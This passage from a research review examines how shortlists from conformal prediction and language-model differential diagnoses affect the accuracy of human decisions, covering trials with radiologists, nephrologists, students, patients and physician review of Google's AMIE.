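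- If the person was right, they would also have been right with every shorter list that contains the answer, and wrong with every shorter list that omits it.
- If the person was wrong although the answer was on the list, they would have been wrong with every longer list too.
- If the answer was not on the list, they would have been wrong with every shorter list.

The algorithm starts from the middle cut-off and can learn something about at least half of the cut-offs from one answer, half of the remainder from the next, and so on. With 120 cut-offs, it needs about seven answers to cover them all. It then drops any cut-off whose most optimistic accuracy estimate is below another's most pessimistic one, and starts again.

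Researchers measure such algorithms by their *regret*, the number of right answers they lose on average by not using the best cut-off from the start. With *m* possible cut-offs, after *t* answers out of a planned total of *T*, regret grows at most in proportion to √(m t log T) for standard algorithms and √(t log m log T) for this one. The second bound is much smaller when there are many cut-offs. However, the algorithm eventually needs the right answer to every case, which isn't available in much of medicine.

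### Strict or lenient

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an online experiment in which 2,751 people gave 194,407 labels to 1,200 photographs. The photographs showed things like bears, boats and ovens, in 16 categories, and were distorted enough to be hard to recognize. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%. For each photograph, the participants collectively saw every list that any cut-off could produce, so the researchers could find the best cut-off by simple counting. At the best cut-offs, people using a strict system were more accurate than both the classifier and people working alone.

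The weaker monotonicity assumption held up. Among lists that contained the answer, people did better with shorter ones, except on easy photographs, where nearly everyone was right anyway. The stronger assumption cannot be tested, but the method doesn't seem to depend on it heavily. When the researchers scrambled which lists had led to right answers for every photograph, one of their algorithms still chose a cut-off only 3.8% less accurate than the best one.

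Some participants used a lenient version that let them choose "Other" and name a category outside the list. People did worse with this version at every cut-off worth considering.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts. With the lenient system, people correctly left a list that lacked the answer less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the list. This doesn't quite isolate the cause, because the second count combines wrong answers from outside the list, which a strict system prevents, with wrong choices from the list, which it still allows. Whatever the explanation, people gave better answers with the strict system.

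A strict system also automates part of the work. When a list has only one label, the person has nothing to decide, so the classifier decides the cases where its confidence is highest and the person chooses in the others. Straitouri and colleagues point out that in some settings the best system may show either a single label or all of them, which divides the cases between machine and person.

It is unclear how far this applies to professionals. The participants were members of the public who saw only the picture, which the classifier also had. A doctor may have examined the patient and taken a history that no classifier has seen. If free to choose outside the list, the doctor could therefore be right in many more of the cases where it omits the correct answer. For the woman with the blind eye, a strict list of GPT-4's five diagnoses would have excluded the correct diagnosis, uveal melanoma.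 Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for studies with domain experts but mention cost as an obstacle, since their own study cost £7,150 without any experts. Straitouri and colleagues also say that the expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. For now, the evidence favors strict lists where the person has no information that the classifier lacks.

### Harm to people who would have been right

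A strict shortlist will sometimes exclude a correct answer that the person would have given unaided. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, try to limit how often this happens. They say counterfactual harm occurs when a person's unaided answer is right but their answer with the system would have been wrong. The harm rate is the share of all cases in which this occurs.

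No one can observe both answers, but the monotonicity assumptions help in estimating the harm rate. Working alone is the same as choosing from a list of every label. Under the stronger assumption, a person who chooses correctly from that full list also chooses correctly from any shorter list that contains the correct label. So harm occurs exactly when the person would be right alone and the list omits the correct answer. A hospital could estimate the harm rate from records of its doctors' unaided diagnoses before anyone uses the system on a patient.

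In an example of 1,000 cases, a person working alone gets 760 right. The list omits the correct answer in 100 cases, 20 of which the person would have got right alone. Under the stronger assumption, the harm rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

Under the weaker assumption, 2% is only the lower bound. In the 900 cases where the list contains the answer, the person is right at least as often on average with the list as without it, so the list causes no more new errors than it corrects. It can correct at most the 160 cases that the person gets wrong alone, so it can harm at most 160 more. Adding these to the 20 cases in the lower bound gives an upper bound of 180 in 1,000, or 18%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the bounds is often large in real data too.

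To limit harm, they use *conformal risk control*, which extends conformal prediction from omitted answers to any loss that never increases as lists get longer. A designer with 99 past cases and a limit of 5% lengthens the lists until they omit the correct answer in at most four of the cases the person got right alone. The calculation counts the unknown new case as harmed, so four harmed cases give (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. Under the stronger assumption, the expected harm on a new case is then at most 5%.

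Under the weaker assumption, the designer must also limit the second part of the upper bound, which consists of cases that the person gets wrong without the list but that the list covers. That part grows as lists get longer, so there may be no cut-off that satisfies both limits. The person in the example is wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, so lists with good coverage could not meet a 5% limit even if they did no harm.

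Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 32,431 answers that 145 people had given without help to photographs of the same kind, using five classifiers, and then on the data from the experiment with 2,751 people. Every system that narrowed the choice caused some harm. The cut-off that made people most accurate exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so a designer has to give up some accuracy to turn fewer right answers into wrong ones. Deciding how much to give up requires a moral judgment, because a patient whose doctor would have made the right diagnosis without the system may have a stronger complaint than one whose doctor would have been wrong either way. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad, and it limits only the average harm, which could fall mostly on one group of patients.

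*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) addresses the same problem, but has the person help build the prediction set instead of receiving a finished one. It reports that the resulting sets outperform those built by the person or the AI alone.

### Tests by other groups

The experiments described so far come from the group that designed the systems. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran an independent trial and pre-registered it, publishing their analysis plan in advance. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions: no help, a fixed list of the model's top three answers, or a conformal list of varying length. They matched the two kinds of list for coverage and told participants what the coverage was. The system was lenient, so participants could also choose answers that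 were not on the list.

| Task | Labels | Model's first answer right | Coverage of conformal lists | Average length | Gain over lists of three, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from odd angles | 20 | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 10 | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 0.4 |
| Types of names in sentences | 10 | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed lists of three labels in every task, and the differences were statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from conformal lists with a single label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, the researchers used a less efficient method whose lists averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, mainly because fewer lists had a single label. Conformal lists didn't consistently make people faster.

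These gains are over people without help or with worse lists. In the emotion and name tasks, the model's first answer was right more often than people with any kind of list. For emotions, people with lists were right 59.1% of the time and the model 67.2%. The right answer was on the list 91.8% of the time, so people must have picked it in fewer than two-thirds of the cases where it was available. In the object task, people beat the model both with and without lists. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, in which human-AI combinations do best when the person is the stronger of the two.

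Participants chose from the conformal lists about as often as the stated coverage, for example 92% of the time when coverage was 92%. They chose from fixed-length lists slightly more often than the stated coverage. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the varying length helps people see when to trust a list. The matching percentages don't prove this, since someone can reject 8% of lists and still reject the wrong ones. The model had particular trouble with some objects, including bandages, batteries and buckets, and for these the lists tended to make people less accurate than they were alone.

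Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got a less favorable result on a harder task. Their 600 participants each labeled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the images had heavy blur, snow, frost or similar damage that was absent from the calibration data. One group had no help, one saw the model's top answer, one saw its top ten, and one saw a conformal list. On ordinary images, people did no better with conformal lists than with the other displays, and sometimes did worse. On the damaged images, they did somewhat better with conformal lists.

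The length of the lists probably explains much of this. They averaged 51.5 labels for some of the hard, undamaged images and 90.8 for some of the hard, damaged ones. People had to search them without the model's score for each label, which the other two displays showed. But a very long list can still be better than a short one that omits the right answer. On the hard, damaged images, the model's first answer was almost never right and its top ten contained the right answer in only 20% to 60% of cases, while the conformal lists contained it in 90%.

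No theorem guaranteed that 90%, because damaged images are not exchangeable with undamaged ones. The lists grew as the model became less certain, which happened to be enough to reach 90%. With other selections of damaged images, Zhang and colleagues found coverage nearer 80%, below the 95% they had aimed for. A model that gives wrong answers with high confidence under new conditions would produce short lists that omit the correct answer, and nothing in the display would warn the person.

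The two studies suggest that conformal lists help when they are short, and especially when they often narrow to one label. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study didn't seem to notice much difference between the kinds of display. They offered roughly the same amount for each kind when asked what they would pay to keep theirs.

### Whether conformal lists are the right lists

A conformal list with the usual score always consists of the classifier's top-ranked options, down to some cutoff. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) shows that for many kinds of data, the list that makes people most accurate is not one of these. For example, suppose a classifier correctly gives diagnosis A a probability of 50%, B 30% and C 20%. The doctor always recognizes C but can't tell A from B, and guesses between them when both are on the list.

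| List | Right, and truth is A | Right, and truth is B | Right, and truth is C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A, B | 25% | 15% | 0% | 40% |
| A, B, C | 25% | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| A, C | 50% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The best list skips the second most likely diagnosis, B, because it only confuses the doctor. A conformal predictor can produce the first three lists but not the fourth. De Toni and colleagues therefore propose replacing the single cut-off with a greedy algorithm, which builds each list by taking the best next step. Working alone, the doctor would have diagnosed half of the B patients correctly, but with the fourth list she gets none of them right. The list therefore causes counterfactual harm in 15% of all cases, while raising accuracy by 10 points.

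In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic problem that there is no well-defined best way to use a conformal list. A doctor who knows that a patient has a 5% chance of meningitis can weigh that against the risks of a test. But a list of "flu, meningitis" is compatible with a 5% chance and with a 50% chance, and the right decision may differ between the two. The doctor also can't tell how likely this particular list is to omit the answer, since the 10% is an average over all lists. Treating every item as equally likely, as the guesser in Ding and colleagues' simulation does, is one possible strategy, but the method gives no reason to prefer it over any other.

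Hullman and colleagues accept that when several answers fit the evidence, a list may make this clearer than a single answer with a confidence figure. They compare lists with calibrated probabilities used ideally, but people don't use probabilities ideally either. Still, designers usually keep a person in the process because they expect that person to know something the model doesn't, and conformal prediction has no way to include that knowledge. A strict system discards it whenever it points to an answer outside the list, while a lenient one leaves the person to work out when to rely on it.

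### Sequences of decisions and groups of experts

Narrowing the choices also works for some sequential decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a wildfire-fighting game on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread at random to some neighboring tiles. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the system let the player choose only among those that scored close to the best.

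A parameter ε controlled how much choice the player had. At ε = 0 the player could choose almost only the agent's favorite tile, and at ε = 1 the player could choose any burning tile. Small changes in ε change the player's average result only slightly, because the system adds a little randomness to the lists. The researchers could therefore look for good values of ε by testing the middle of each range and then searching the promising ranges more closely. The best values were around 0.1. With these, players scored 29.65% better than people without help and 2.31% better than the agent alone, on a measure based on how many tiles caught fire.

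The gain over the agent is small but statistically significant. It is notable because the agent was much better than people on their own, and combinations usually fall short in that situation. Part of the explanation is that one end of the scale is close to the agent acting alone and the other is the person acting alone, so a designer who finds the best setting in between should do at least as well on average as the better of the two. Any gain beyond that depends on the task, and a simple game with clear rules and immediate results is a favorable place to look for one. These lists also carry no coverage guarantee.

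Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, extend the method to several people. Everyone first gives an answer without help. The system then selects the people whose answers are on the conformal list and whose past record suggests that they can be relied on for this kind of case. Those people choose again, from the list only, and the majority wins. Paat and Shen simulated this with records of how people had labeled 10,000 small photographs in ten categories. With five people and the strongest of three classifiers, the results were:

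| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 95.2% |
| Classifier alone | 96.3% |
| One person with a conformal list | 97.7% |
| Selected people with a conformal list | 98.5% |

The last step removes about a third of the remaining errors but takes five people's time. The people's final choices came from the same kind of model that Straitouri and colleagues used in 2022, so no one has yet shown that real groups would do as well. The calculation also assumes that the experts make mistakes independently, which is unlikely when they all look at the same image.

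## Choosing from a list of possible diagnoses

A *differential diagnosis* is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors learn to make these lists, and computer programs have made them since the 1970s. Unlike conformal lists, the lists in this section have no guaranteed coverage. The systems were also lenient, so doctors could write down a diagnosis that was not on the list.

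### Lists before language models

*INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant* describes an early program that covered all of general internal medicine. The program used a large store of medical knowledge and rules of thumb to build a differential diagnosis and narrow it down. Two later programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), also took a patient's findings and returned a ranked list of diseases. ILIAD covered 920 diseases and estimated the probability of each candidate. QMR covered 623 and rated the link between each finding and each disease on five-point scales that had no statistical basis.

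Researchers could test diagnostic programs without involving the doctors who would use them. In *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases, and ILIAD, QMR and two other programs each ranked the possible diagnoses. No program did best on every measure.

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) asked 216 people at three academic medical centers to list possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first alone and then after consulting one of two diagnostic programs, ILIAD or QMR. A third of the participants were faculty physicians, a third were senior residents and a third were fourth-year medical students. The correct diagnosis was on the participant's own list in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and in 45.4% after it.

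After the consultation, people added the right diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, a net gain of 115. No comparison group looked at the cases a second time without a program, so some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the programs.

Students gained more than residents and faculty. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later trial with general practitioners, recalculated the result without the students and found a rise from 46.4% to 50.8%. QMR helped more than ILIAD, even though it covered fewer diseases and gave no probabilities.

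*Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* evaluated another program, Isabel. Its users added at least one clinically important diagnosis to their own list in 94 of 751 case episodes (12.5%) and deleted none. This is an easier test than Friedman's, because a diagnosis can be important to consider without being correct.

The trial with general practitioners used a much simpler method than either program. Doctors saw a list of possible diagnoses at the start of the case, before they had formed any ideas, and their accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that suggestions make little difference once doctors have a hypothesis. Many later trials, like Friedman's, ask for the doctor's own diagnosis before showing the list, so they may underestimate what an early list can do. But when the list comes first, nobody knows what the doctor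 would have thought alone, so researchers can't count the right answers lost because of the list.

### How a language model makes its list

A language model reads the case and writes its list a piece of text at a time, following any instructions about length and order, rather than scoring the diseases in a database. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) gave a case report to AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system for medical reasoning, and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses, one per line, covering many different possibilities.

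Four of the ten diagnoses in the sample list are T-cell cancers that can affect the skin: the first three entries, Sézary syndrome, adult T-cell leukemia/lymphoma and mycosis fungoides, and the eighth, "cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, not otherwise specified". The other entries include eczema, psoriasis, a severe drug reaction and, in last place, lupus. Because the four cancers overlap, the list contains fewer separate ideas than its length suggests.

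Newer versions of AMIE also interview the patient. The version in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) keeps a working differential diagnosis during the conversation and chooses questions that help distinguish the candidates. This spares the doctor the typing that ILIAD and QMR required. But if a disease never gets onto the working list, AMIE may never ask about it, and then the transcript won't contain the evidence a doctor would need to think of it.

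The same model can give quite different lists for the same patient. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases and asked each model five times for its ten most likely diagnoses. They measured agreement between lists with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of diagnoses two lists share divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both. Two lists of ten that share three diagnoses have a similarity of 3/17, or 0.18. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.152. Most of the more accurate models were also among the less stable, so a doctor who asks twice may well see a new diagnosis the second time.

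OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest top-10 accuracy, at 70.3%. Yu and colleagues also report the *mean reciprocal rank*, which depends on where the right diagnosis appears in the list. A list scores 1 if the right diagnosis comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and 0 if it is missing. Four lists that rank the right diagnosis first, second, fourth and not at all would average (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.44. On this measure o1-preview scored 0.577. The scale penalizes a drop from first place to second as much as a drop from second place off the list, and few doctors would agree that these are equally bad.

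Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues marked "metabolic toxicity" wrong when the full answer was manganese poisoning. Yu and colleagues required models to name the disease but graded doctors on a five-point scale, because doctors often write cautious admission notes, such as "left scapular lesion under investigation", even when they clearly suspect something specific. For this reason, they didn't directly compare the accuracy of the doctors and the models.

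Many trials score doctors, as well as the system, by top-*k* accuracy. If doctors may submit three or ten diagnoses, they can improve their score by copying the system's suggestions onto their own list without deciding between them. A doctor's top-1 accuracy is a better measure of whether the list helped them choose.

### Five diagnoses or one line of reasoning

Spitzer and colleagues compared a list with other ways of presenting a model's answer. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to one of four groups. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The trial took place in late 2025, but the advice came from a February 2024 version of GPT-4.

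| What the radiologists saw | Radiologists | GPT-4 alone | Gain over no help, in points | Followed GPT-4's first diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case only | 24 | – | – | – |
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% first, 80% anywhere | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

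The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. The gain from the list was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −4.0 to 9.0), and neither was the gain from the single diagnosis (−1.8 to 11.8). Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly helped (5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 9.7 points better than those who saw the list and 7.2 points better than those who saw the single diagnosis.

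Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. But when GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, they generally counted it as right if any of the five was correct, while each radiologist had to choose one.

Their main explanation for the result is that a radiologist who reads each step of the reasoning can notice one that doesn't fit the scan and reject the conclusion. The list gave only a short justification for each of five diagnoses, so there was less to check. A list may also look complete when it isn't. Spitzer and colleagues cite research from the 1970s on fault trees, which are branching diagrams of everything that could cause a breakdown. People shown a diagram with missing branches tended not to notice how much was absent, and Spitzer and colleagues say that this illusion of completeness grows with the number of branches shown. A list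 of five diagnoses could likewise discourage a radiologist from thinking of a sixth.

Another possible explanation is that the list was worse advice. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, whereas the diagnosis with reasoning was wrong in four. The rates at which people followed wrong advice therefore come from a different, small set of cases for each format. The trial also doesn't report how often radiologists without help made the same mistakes as GPT-4, so some of those who "followed" a wrong diagnosis may have arrived at it themselves.

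Spitzer and colleagues ran several further analyses to deal with such differences, and these don't all agree:

- When they allowed for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, the reasoning still did significantly better than the list.
- When they allowed for the time radiologists took and the length of the texts, the list group did significantly *worse* than the group without help, by 4.8 points.
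- When they allowed for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage of reasoning over no help remained, at 15.1 points. But they report the difference between reasoning and the list as 3.9 points, which was not significant.
- When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists with the list were right 95.8% of the time and those with the reasoning 94.0%, compared with 77.6% for those without help.

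The last analysis suggests that a list does no harm when it is as accurate as the alternatives. But for scores to be that high, GPT-4 must have been right in most of the remaining cases, so we can learn little from them about what happens when a list is wrong. The trial is good evidence that these radiologists got more from GPT-4's reasoning than from its list, but weaker evidence that the list format itself caused the difference.

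Yu and colleagues had 28 doctors diagnose five cases each, first from the admission record alone, then with a list of ten diagnoses from o1, and finally with o1's analysis and reasoning as well. Scores rose significantly after the doctors saw the list but not after they saw the reasoning. This doesn't contradict Spitzer and colleagues, whose radiologists saw the reasoning without a list and before giving any answer, while Yu's doctors had already committed to an answer twice.

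### People, models and the two together

Four other trials tested people with and without a language model's help, as well as the model alone. McDuff and colleagues had 20 internists work on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The internists first listed up to ten diagnoses unaided, then did so again with either AMIE or ordinary search tools. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues collected 556 answers to complex kidney cases from 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). Participants in the AI group answered first and then saw suggestions from GPT-5.

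In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an assistant listened and kept an updated list of diagnoses on the screen. The study lists the company that makes the assistant among its affiliations. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 German medical students worked on three written cases. Half the students could use books and websites, and the other half could also ask ChatGPT for five diagnoses with a likelihood for each.

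| Trial | Model | Right answer counts if it is | People without the model | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | AMIE, built on PaLM 2 | Among up to ten | 33.6% (44.5% with search) | 59.1% | 51.8% |
| Same trial | Same | First | 15.9% (24.3% with search) | 29.2% | 25.2% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Among three | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Assistant using GPT-4o | Among three | 62.3% | Not clearly different from the assisted doctors | 74.6% |
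| Roemer and colleagues | GPT-4o | First | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |

All of these models are old, and even GPT-5, the newest, has several successors. People's scores without help also depend on what other resources they had. The nephrologists and the family doctors had no reference works, so the gains in those two trials are probably larger than a doctor with a search engine would see.

In the nephrology trial, GPT-5 was right in 178 cases in which the participant's first answer was wrong. Participants corrected their answer in 85 of these cases and stayed wrong in the other 93. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is people's ability to recognize a correct suggestion, and point to two earlier trials with a similar pattern. In the trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 did not score significantly differently from doctors without it, and the model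 alone outscored both groups by 16 points. In the trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), doctors scored 82% and 85% in two versions of a collaborative workflow and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%.

In McDuff and colleagues' study, AMIE's unfiltered list contained the right diagnosis more often than the internists' final lists, even though filtering suggestions is the reason for having a doctor there. One explanation that came up in interviews was that the internists tended to stick to the list they had written before seeing AMIE's. This is the opposite of the anchoring in Donahue and colleagues' model, where the person's ranking drifts toward the machine's. The internists also dropped suggestions they considered irrelevant.

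AMIE mostly helped the internists consider more diagnoses. With its help, the right diagnosis was on their list in 51.8% of cases, compared with 44.5% for those using search. But they put it first about as often (25.2% with AMIE and 24.3% with search). Their lists also grew from an average of 6.4 diagnoses to 7.6. Cusacovich and colleagues likewise found a significant gain when they counted the top three diagnoses, but an inconclusive one when they counted only the first (47.8% without the assistant and 57.0% with it). In the nephrology trial, however, doctors put the right diagnosis first in 51.5% of cases, up from 33.0%, and this gain was almost as large as the gain for the top three. So a list can help doctors choose among diagnoses as well as think of more of them, at least when they have no other source of help and the model is much better than they are.

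### Who gains from a list

Doctors who know less about a disease have more to gain from seeing its name. Yu and colleagues recruited seven doctors at each of four levels: doctors just out of residency, attending physicians from other specialties, attending hematologists and consultant hematologists. Both groups of non-specialists improved significantly after they saw o1's list, and the specialists didn't. The specialists did significantly better than the others before seeing the list. The difference was no longer significant afterward, although with seven doctors in each group the trial could have missed quite a large one.

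Friedman and colleagues had found the same tendency with ILIAD and QMR. Bentegeac and colleagues instead found that participants gained about equally regardless of specialty or experience, but caution that their trial was too small to rule out differences.

Cusacovich and colleagues report a sharper contrast. Doctors with the assistant did 43.9 points better than doctors without it in the hardest quarter of cases, but 7.7 points worse in the easiest quarter. The loss on easy cases is plausible, since further suggestions can only hurt a doctor who already has the right diagnosis. However, the researchers classified cases as hard or easy by how well the unassisted doctors in the same trial did on them, and there were only about three unassisted attempts per case. If those few doctors did badly on a case by chance, it counted as hard and the assistant looked good, and the reverse happened if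 they did well by chance. Chance alone would therefore produce some of the contrast, which Cusacovich and colleagues treat as a hypothesis to test.

Doctors and models also tend to struggle with the same patients. In Yu and colleagues' records, doctors' admission diagnoses tended to be better for patients whose disease the models ranked highly (a correlation of 0.65). All seven models did poorly on four diseases with few typical keywords in the patients' records. This limits what a list can add, because when a doctor most needs a suggestion, the model often doesn't have the right one either. There were exceptions in both directions, including patients whom a doctor had diagnosed correctly but whose disease was missing from the model's list of ten.

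### When the list is wrong

Yu and colleagues found that doctors rarely improved their answers when the list lacked the right diagnosis. The odds that an answer stayed the same or got worse were about 46 times higher than when the list included the right diagnosis, and seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868. The analysis also can't measure counterfactual harm, because it doesn't separate doctors who never had the right answer from those who had it and abandoned it.

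The doctors rated the misleading lists as less useful, but only after they had learned the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that anyone noticed the problem in time.

Cusacovich and colleagues came closer to separating the assistant's influence from coincidental agreement, because their assistant also ran in the background during consultations in which doctors couldn't see it. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in an estimated 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't. Well over half of the apparent deference to the assistant may therefore have been doctors making the same mistake independently. The 17-point difference estimates the effect of seeing the suggestion, but it was not statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues' figure of 63% to 80% for the list is hard to interpret without a similar comparison.

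In the nephrology trial, only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This is probably less reassuring than it sounds, because the 69 seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 was also right and could not have misled anyone.

Roemer and colleagues describe the clearest case of harm, which involved a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, one of their three patients. In the AI group, 73.5% of students had the right diagnosis before using ChatGPT, and 52.9% had it afterward. ChatGPT's first suggestion was usually juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. Only one student had thought of this before, but afterward it was the first choice in 38.2% of answers. Two students who suspected an error exposed it by asking ChatGPT about the age limit for the juvenile disease, and they kept their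 original, correct diagnosis.

This is also the only one of the four trials that reports higher accuracy for people with the model than for the model alone. The students gave 79 right answers out of 102 and ChatGPT gave 73, and the difference comes entirely from the same patient. The students were right about her 18 times out of 34, and ChatGPT was right 6 times. For the other two patients, ChatGPT was right 67 times out of 68 and the students with its help 61 times. The students did better overall because they rejected ChatGPT's advice about half the time in the one case where it was usually wrong. With only three cases, a different choice of patients could easily have reversed the result.

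Using ChatGPT also made the students more confident. Without it, students who felt surer of a diagnosis were more likely to be right, but after they used it, their confidence was no longer related to their accuracy. A supervisor could then no longer tell from a student's confidence which diagnoses needed a second look.

### When patients do the choosing

Members of the public have less medical knowledge to help them choose. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten invented scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care to seek and name the medical conditions behind their decision. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024. The others used whatever they normally would, which for most was a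 search engine or the National Health Service website.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People without a model had significantly better odds of naming one, 1.76 times those of people using the models. The models alone were right about what care to seek in 56.3% of cases, while people using them were right in no more than 44.2%, about the same as people without them.

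The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

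The rest of the loss came when the model named a relevant condition but people didn't include it in their answer. On average, the models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and people's final answers named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have matched the models' percentage, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones. They also had to find the suggestions in ordinary conversation, where they weren't listed or ordered.

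Developers couldn't have discovered this by testing the models alone, or by having another model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o as the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios. Newer models may ask better questions and get more information from people, but it would take another test with real users to find out whether people then choose better from the models' suggestions.

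### Doctors reviewing AMIE's diagnoses

In Google's more recent work with AMIE, the system questions the patient and a doctor makes the diagnosis. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. It was not allowed to give them individual medical advice, which is work for licensed professionals. It wrote a note with a probable diagnosis, the alternatives and a plan, along with a draft message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician then read the note, edited it and decided whether to send the message. For comparison, early-career physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants did AMIE's part under the same rules, and the reviewers didn't know who had written each note.

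AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of its cases and included it somewhere on its list in 91.7%. The early-career physicians ranked it first in 53.3% and the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 63.3%. The clinicians were doing an unfamiliar task by text message, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates their abilities.

Independent physicians who compared the versions judged that the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. When the notes came from early-career physicians, editing improved the diagnoses in 12 of 60. Edits are naturally less likely to improve a good draft and more likely to make it worse. Reviewers also tended to shorten AMIE's wordy notes, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, which may have lowered the edited notes' scores without making the diagnosis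 less accurate. They approved the draft message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

Reviewing took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. That is a benefit if the diagnoses are good, but the trial doesn't show what the reviewers contributed to safety. They never diagnosed the patients from the interview alone, so their performance without the system can't be compared with their performance with it, or with the system's own.

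Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a Boston clinic in 2025. It interviewed 100 patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched each conversation and could stop it. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's records eight weeks later, was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%. Independent physicians who didn't know where each list came from rated AMIE's lists and the clinicians' lists about equally good.

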